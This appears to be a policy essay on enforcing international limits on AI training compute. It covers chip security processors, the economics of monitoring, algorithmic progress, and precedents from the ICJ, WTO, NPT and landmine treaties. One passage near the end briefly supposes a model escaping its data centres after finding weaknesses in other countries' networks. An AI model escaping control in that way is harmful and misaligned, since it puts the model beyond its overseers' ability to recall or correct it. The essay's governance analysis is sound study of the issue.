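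Several parties would each hold a secret cryptographic key, and the processor would accept new rules only if all of them had signed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could jointly act as one of these parties. Suppose the United States, China and a group of weaker states held one key each. If the first two agreed to raise the compute limit, chips in Texas and Shanghai would reject the change until the group signed too, so the group could block it without a court or sanctions.

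The power of that refusal depends on what happens when a set of rules expires, which might be every three months.

- **If the chips shut down,** any approver could stop AI everywhere. A state that had secretly defeated the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.
- **If a majority could extend the old rules,** the group could prevent a looser limit, but the leading states could keep an outdated one in force.
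- **If the chips switched to basic rules,** they could still run existing models but not develop new ones. By refusing to sign, the group could halt development while hospitals kept their AI tools.

The last arrangement would give weaker states more control than any seat without a veto on a two-member council. The group would still have to agree on when to sign, and the United States or China could put pressure on individual members.

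All sides would also have to trust the chips. The United States and China could each build a security processor, and every chip could carry both, so that neither country could cheat without the other. A third country could then rely on the chips as long as those two did not conspire. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand and always recognised tampering, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips. That many H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so a 37% chance of missing them is high.

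A state with its own chip factories could leave the system by making chips without the security processor. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for others to react. The United States would still depend on foreign suppliers, who could slow its exit, while China could leave with the less advanced chips that SMIC makes. Both countries also have millions of older chips without the processor, which inspectors would have to keep tracking. Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification alone may be more stable, because a state that detected a breach could abandon the limits immediately, without first having to unlock its own chips.

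### Why growing compute shortens an agreement's life

Verification has to find a breach while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time shrinks. In its scenario, two countries stop developing more capable AI when the follower is six months behind the leader, but each keeps adding chips, and its compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7.

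Gan then asks when monitoring becomes too expensive. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1 if the other side detects the breach and resumes the race. Cheating no longer beats cooperating once the chance of detection reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

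Monitoring has to become more intensive as the time available to detect a breach shrinks. In Gan's example, monitoring initially reduces each country's payoff from cooperation by 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is more than it would get from a race. After two years the reduction is 1.80, leaving 0.70, and both countries would rather race. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the reduction is half as large, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, but if it is twice as large, the two countries never sign. Gan chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts.

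The model leaves out weaker states, but it suggests two ways they could help. Supplier states could make monitoring easier by sharing their sales records, and they could slow the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months and this source of instability would disappear. The council of two could cap chip production for the same purpose, and the supplier states would carry out the cap.

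Weaker states might also want more monitoring than the leaders would pay for. At the level that makes cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. That may satisfy two governments that each expect the other to act in its own interest, but a third country that would suffer from a successful breach might want the chance below 10%. In Gan's example, this would take six times as much monitoring at the start and cost each leader 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. Other states would have to pay for much of the difference.

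### Better algorithms and the power to lower limits

Even if nobody cheated and no new chips appeared, a fixed limit would become too high, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 within the 10²⁴ limit by the end of 2025, and would need only a third of the limit a year later.

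To keep AI ability at the same level, the ban's threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 4 × 10²¹ after five, which is below the level at which monitoring now begins. The largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year. In four or five years, that limit would reach ordinary home computers, which MIRI estimates have between a third and a tenth of an H100's capacity. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven.

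This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. A handful of people working on a new method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. AI models can do research too. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved greatly since then, so inspectors might now also have to check what approved models are working on.

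If research progressed despite the ban, somebody would have to lower the limits. Under the draft, the Director-General could lower them immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the old limit would return unless both leading states accepted the new one. In the agency with equal votes, a majority of the council could make the change permanent. If chips required every approver's signature, the state least worried about AI could block the change.

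A treaty could avoid such a deadlock by cutting the limit by two-thirds every year unless the council agreed to stop. A leading state that wanted to keep the old limit would then need the other members' consent. The drafters would have to guess the right rate years in advance, and if the research ban worked, the cuts would eventually forbid harmless models.

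## What happens when a powerful state refuses or withdraws

A treaty that lowered its compute limit every year would work only while the leading states obeyed it. Weaker states have been legally in the right against great powers before, in courts, in trade disputes and under arms treaties, but in most of these cases a ruling could do the stronger state little harm.

### Nicaragua's case against the United States

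In early 1984 the CIA organised the mining of Nicaragua's harbours as part of a campaign against its left-wing government that also involved arming the Contra rebels. Nicaragua sued in April at the International Court of Justice, which can judge only states that have accepted its jurisdiction, as the United States had in 1946. Within a month the judges ordered the United States to stop obstructing Nicaraguan ports. In January 1985, after losing the argument over jurisdiction, the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case.

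According to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court ruled in June 1986 that the United States had broken its duties not to use force against another state, intervene in its affairs, infringe its sovereignty or interrupt peaceful shipping. The court ordered it to stop and to pay reparations. By then the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Only the Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, and in October 1986 the United States vetoed a council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua filed its claim for damages in 1988, then dropped the case in 1991 under a new government that wanted American aid.

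The judgment seems to have changed very little, though Congress did restrain the campaign for a time. The mining had stopped in the spring of 1984, around the time the US Senate condemned it by 84 votes to 12. Congress cut off military aid to the Contras later that year, long before the judgment, and restored it a few months after the court ruled.

### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda had about 70,000 people when it won a case against the United States at the World Trade Organization. Online gambling was its second-largest employer after tourism, and many of the customers were American. In the 1994 agreement on trade in services, the United States had opened its market for "other recreational services". Antigua argued in 2003 that this included gambling and that American laws against foreign betting sites therefore broke the agreement.

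*The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) describes how the United States lost a WTO case to Antigua and then failed to comply. The United States argued that it had never meant to include gambling in its trade commitments, but the WTO panel relied on the text rather than on private intentions. On appeal, the judges accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals. The United States still lost because it let some American companies take bets on horse races online. It could have closed that exception or opened it to foreign companies, but it did neither by the April 2006 deadline. A year later, a second panel found that it had not complied.

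In May 2007 the United States became the first WTO member to respond to a ruling by withdrawing the commitment it was found to have broken. WTO rules required it to compensate members that lost access. It settled with the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia by promising to keep other markets open, including warehousing and postal services, but Antigua, which had won the case, got nothing.

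Antigua could still retaliate. Higher tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antiguans, so it asked to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $3.4 billion a year, for instance by selling American films without paying for them. The United States said the figure should be $500,000. The arbitrator estimated Antigua's lost revenue in two ways.

| Step | From total gambling revenue | From revenue per employee |
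|---|---|---|
| Estimated annual loss | $304 million | $196 million |
| After allowing for competitors | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse-race betting only, 11% of the total | $18 million | $14 million |
| After allowing for market growth | $23 million | $18 million |

The average, rounded up, was $21 million a year. Most of the reduction came from counting only horse-race betting, where the United States had discriminated.

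The WTO gave its formal permission in January 2013 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013), but Antigua had still not used it in June 2014 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2014). By 2017 the United States owed about $200 million and had offered about $2 million (New, *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*, 2017). India, China and groups of African, Caribbean and Pacific states urged a settlement at a 2023 meeting (Antigua News, 2023). Washington said it was willing to work on one if the effort was genuine. By 2025 the Antiguan government had nearly given up (Jamaica Observer, *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute*, 2025). Officials now put the debt at around $500 million (Caribbean Life, *Antigua says the US will never repay it*). USTR's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*,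 still lists the dispute as pending.

Antigua had reason to be cautious, since about a third of its tourists came from the United States. It depends on Washington in other ways too. Before the UN's latest vote on the American embargo against Cuba, Antigua had decided to support Cuba. Prime Minister Gaston Browne said the government changed its mind after the State Department warned that this would endanger talks on visas, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Antigua-et-Barbuda modifie son vote à l'ONU sur Cuba après un avertissement*. If Antigua gave up a symbolic vote under that pressure, it is unlikely to start copying American films.

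Larger countries also struggle to get a final ruling now. In September 2026, the United States blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). In November, it blocked Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*, 2026). If Brazil asks again, it will get the panel unless every member opposes it. But if the United States lost, it could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no judges, and the ruling would have no legal effect.

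### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Marshall Islands

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. All other members give up the right to build any and must accept inspections, which the treaty does not require of the five. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and under Article VI every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. Article VI has no deadline, and nobody inspects the nuclear powers' progress towards disarmament.

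For 25 years the other members had some leverage, because the treaty required a decision in 1995 on how long it would continue. They could have extended it for a fixed period and demanded disarmament before the next renewal. Instead they agreed to make it permanent, in exchange for a statement of principles and a promise to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished that treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never taken effect. Permanence benefited states that feared a nuclear-armed neighbour, but it also removed the non-nuclear members' best opportunity to put pressure on the nuclear powers.

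The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to attribute much of it to Article VI. The last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals expired in February 2026.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it decides for itself whether they justify leaving. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit suspected nuclear sites, and suspended the withdrawal with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice.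 It tested a bomb in 2006. Years of Security Council sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice to try to enforce the disarmament promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Civil Beat, 2016). The United States had tested nuclear weapons at Bikini and Enewetak between 1946 and 1958, when it administered the islands. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six states, including the United States, did not proceed. The claim against India and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty, rested on customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

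In October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain, with the president's casting vote breaking an eight-to-eight tie. The cases against India and Pakistan failed by nine votes to seven, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. The court held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because Britain could not have known that the islands were accusing it of breaking the law. The islands had complained about nuclear powers in general at a conference in Mexico in February 2014. The court's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) notes that Britain was absent and that the statement did not mention British conduct. The judges never considered whether Britain had negotiated in good faith. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling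 on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260.

A government planning a case over AI could easily avoid the islands' procedural mistake by first sending the other state a letter naming the conduct and the rule at issue. It could still sue only a state that had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

### Banning mines and banning nuclear weapons

Even without a court, a treaty can affect states that don't join it if it makes a practice shameful. Charities and middle-sized states, led by Canada, campaigned for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. They took the negotiations outside the UN's disarmament conference because any member could block a decision there. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not sign after the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either.

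American policy nevertheless moved towards the treaty. In 2014 President Obama limited the use of these mines to the Korean peninsula. Trump dropped the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty probably contributed to the limit, though not to the American ban on exporting mines, which began in 1992, before the treaty. The limit was a weak constraint because any president could drop it, but it was still more than Nicaragua or Antigua achieved.

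Five states have left the landmine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. A state at war cannot leave the treaty until the fighting ends, so all five left while they were still at peace. A similar clause in an AI treaty might also lead nervous governments to leave early.

In 2017 the same kind of coalition voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, none of them nuclear-armed. The United States, Britain and France immediately said that they did not intend to ever join. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has visibly changed its policy. China's arsenal has grown from about 350 warheads to 600 or more since the treaty took effect.

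Armies had other ways to do most of what landmines did, and the victims were often farmers and children whose injuries were easy to photograph. Nuclear-armed governments believe their survival depends on their weapons, so disapproval from states that never had nuclear weapons matters little to them by comparison.

### What treaties change on average

A few famous cases might mislead, since people remember the disputes that went badly. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the statistical evidence. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman explains in a summary for Democracy Without Borders. The main analysis used 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

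The studies measured outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, so to compare them the team converted each result into a Z-statistic by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A 4% fall in pollution with a standard error of 2% gives a Z-statistic of 2, and so does a 40% fall with a standard error of 20%. The averages therefore show how consistently researchers could detect an effect, but not how large it was.

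Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some results were the opposite of what was intended. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief on the study, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that breaches have few consequences.

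The study compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by more countries seemed to do worse, perhaps because each additional government wanted some terms weakened.

This is discouraging for the AI proposals of 2026, which consist largely of transparency and oversight measures and come partly from the UN. But the average includes many treaties under which nobody would respond to what was reported. Incident reports between two rivals that are both ready to resume a race could have more effect than reports on children's rights. The finding on enforcement also needs caution, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to obey. Those treaties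 would look effective even if the penalties did nothing.

### Whether high compliance means anything

An older argument centres on what states choose to sign. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes and Oran Young observed that states keep most of their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes breaches. They concluded that breaches usually come from unclear rules, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that help and persuasion work better than sanctions.

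Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states may comply because their treaties require so little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. This is equivalent to the stricter definition of binding.

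Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because they usually make cheating more profitable. Suppose a treaty is worth 6 a year to a state, and cheating for a year would gain it an extra 10. If the other members respond by suspending the treaty for two years, the state loses 12, so it does better to comply. If a deeper treaty were worth 10 a year but cheating gained the state an extra 45, the suspension would have to last five years. In the paper's own model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. They can sustain a 5% cut by threatening two periods of punishment, but even a threat of permanent punishment sustains a cut of only about 37%.

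By this reasoning, a penalty must make the cheat lose at least as much as it gained, however much the victim lost, so fairness is the wrong standard. The WTO based Antigua's $21 million on Antigua's losses rather than on the sum that would make the United States prefer to change its laws.

Some of the paper's best evidence comes from arms control. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, close to what both sides were already planning. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 required much more of them, and several broke it. Downs and colleagues also attribute the success of the oil tanker rules that Keohane and Martin cite partly to penalties, since ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

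The best argument against relying on sanctions comes from Chayes and Chayes, who noted that only major powers can impose them on their own, which makes sanctions a poor foundation for a treaty meant to restrain those powers. Antigua's experience supports this. A deep treaty may need enforcement that the states seeking it cannot provide.

Later researchers tested whether treaties change behaviour or whether the states that sign them would have behaved the same way anyway. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted an IMF rule against restricting payments for trade were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this effect disappeared once she accounted for which countries chose to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar beforehand and still found an effect. So a treaty can probably bind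 some states, but raw compliance rates overstate its effect. The same uncertainty applies to Hoffman's study. Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects around signing than later, when treaties gain legal force. Negotiations may have changed governments' minds, or governments may have signed because they had already changed them.

Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This is encouraging for weaker states, because they can influence ideas about the danger of AI more easily than they can punish the United States.

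### When states leave, and the American exits of 2025 and 2026

A state that dislikes an obligation can also leave the organisation responsible for it. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who wrote the United Nations University brief on withdrawal, found 488 exits across 534 organisations since 1914, mostly through news reports. About a fifth were suspensions. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 average between three and four a year, and the rate has not been rising. States don't carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, and around half of those that leave come back.

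Their research found no systematic link between withdrawal and nationalist or populist governments, and states were no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement. This is mildly good news for the design of an AI treaty, though states that dislike enforcement may never join such organisations in the first place. Rising states have a reason to stay and wait, because they can renegotiate from a stronger position later. A country gaining ground in AI might therefore remain a member for years and demand looser limits without threatening to leave.

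Most withdrawals do not lead other states to leave, but a powerful state's withdrawal makes others more likely. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. Withdrawals rarely cause an organisation to collapse. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that collapse is more likely when founding members leave, but that an economically powerful state's departure can help an organisation survive, perhaps because the remaining members agree on more. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), they argue that investors and other governments trust a state's promises less after it leaves.

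Recent US withdrawals are a large-scale test of these patterns. In January 2025 Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), which took effect a year later. A February order required a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). The United States will leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, for the third time on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 Trump announced exits from another 66 bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

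The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and United Nations University found only a handful of them on the list of 66, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Some of the other bodies on the list have no member states. Trump kept the American seats at the Security Council, where the country has a veto, and at the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. The United States is mostly leaving bodies where it has less influence, which fits Daßler and colleagues' finding that powers without a veto act more radically.

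The clearest known effect is on funding. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and the members approved a 2026–27 budget 21% below the original plan. The agency has cut staff heavily. The other members raised their compulsory contributions by 20%, but that did not fill the gap. In May 2025, with the United States already withdrawing, they adopted a pandemic treaty but postponed the hard question of how countries would share dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. United Nations University suggests that they might not have reached agreement if the United States had taken part.

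An AI body could also survive an American exit and agree on more afterwards. But an AI treaty without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI compute, whereas a pandemic treaty without it still covers most of the world's people.

A powerful state can gain more by threatening to leave an institution than by leaving it. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. The members agreed to terms that cut American costs, and the United States stayed. A leading state could use the same tactic against a compute limit.

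### Whether a violation can be undone

Much of this experience carries over to frontier AI. A leading state can refuse a court's jurisdiction, veto enforcement, or withdraw from the commitment it has broken. Retaliation by a small state would hurt a leading state no more than Antigua's did. Norms would probably spread most easily to states outside an agreement when those states give up little by complying, as with landmines. The American-Chinese understanding on human involvement in military decisions may be one such norm, but a ban on frontier training looks more like the ban on nuclear weapons.

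The main difference with AI is that a violation may be harder to reverse. The United States could open its gambling market at any time and pay Antigua what it owes. South Africa took apart its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and inspectors could check its records against the uranium that remained. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a portable drive, so no inspector could prove that a developer had deleted every copy.

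How much a government can undo depends on when it acts. If it stops a forbidden training run halfway, the developer keeps some knowledge and an unfinished model. If the run is complete but the model stays in known data centres, the home state can still switch it off, as when the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models. Once the developer publishes the model, someone steals a copy or it escapes, no government can recall it. Even if the model never leaves those data centres, switching it off does not erase what it may already have discovered, such as weaknesses in other countries' networks or better ways to train its successor.

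Courts are mostly too slow to stop a training run before it finishes. The International Court of Justice took 26 months to decide Nicaragua's case against the United States, long enough for about eight consecutive training runs the length of GPT-4's. But the court issued its first order in 31 days, soon enough to interrupt one such run. An AI treaty could provide for similar early orders, requiring a suspected run to pause until inspectors had reported. The leading state might ignore the order, but the other members would know this while they could still respond.

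Delayed penalties may also fail to deter a state with a decisive lead in AI. In Downs and colleagues' model, the threat of future punishment deters cheating because both countries will still need each other's markets, but a state with such a lead might not need the other's. And if a forbidden training run ended in a catastrophe, nobody would be left to receive compensation.

Half of the states that leave an organisation come back, but that is little comfort. The United States stayed out of UNESCO for almost two decades after its first exit and then rejoined much the same organisation. A state that left an AI treaty for a single presidential term could come back with every model it had trained in the meantime, and the remaining members would have to decide whether it could keep them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty settled a similar question in 1968 by letting five states keep their nuclear weapons.
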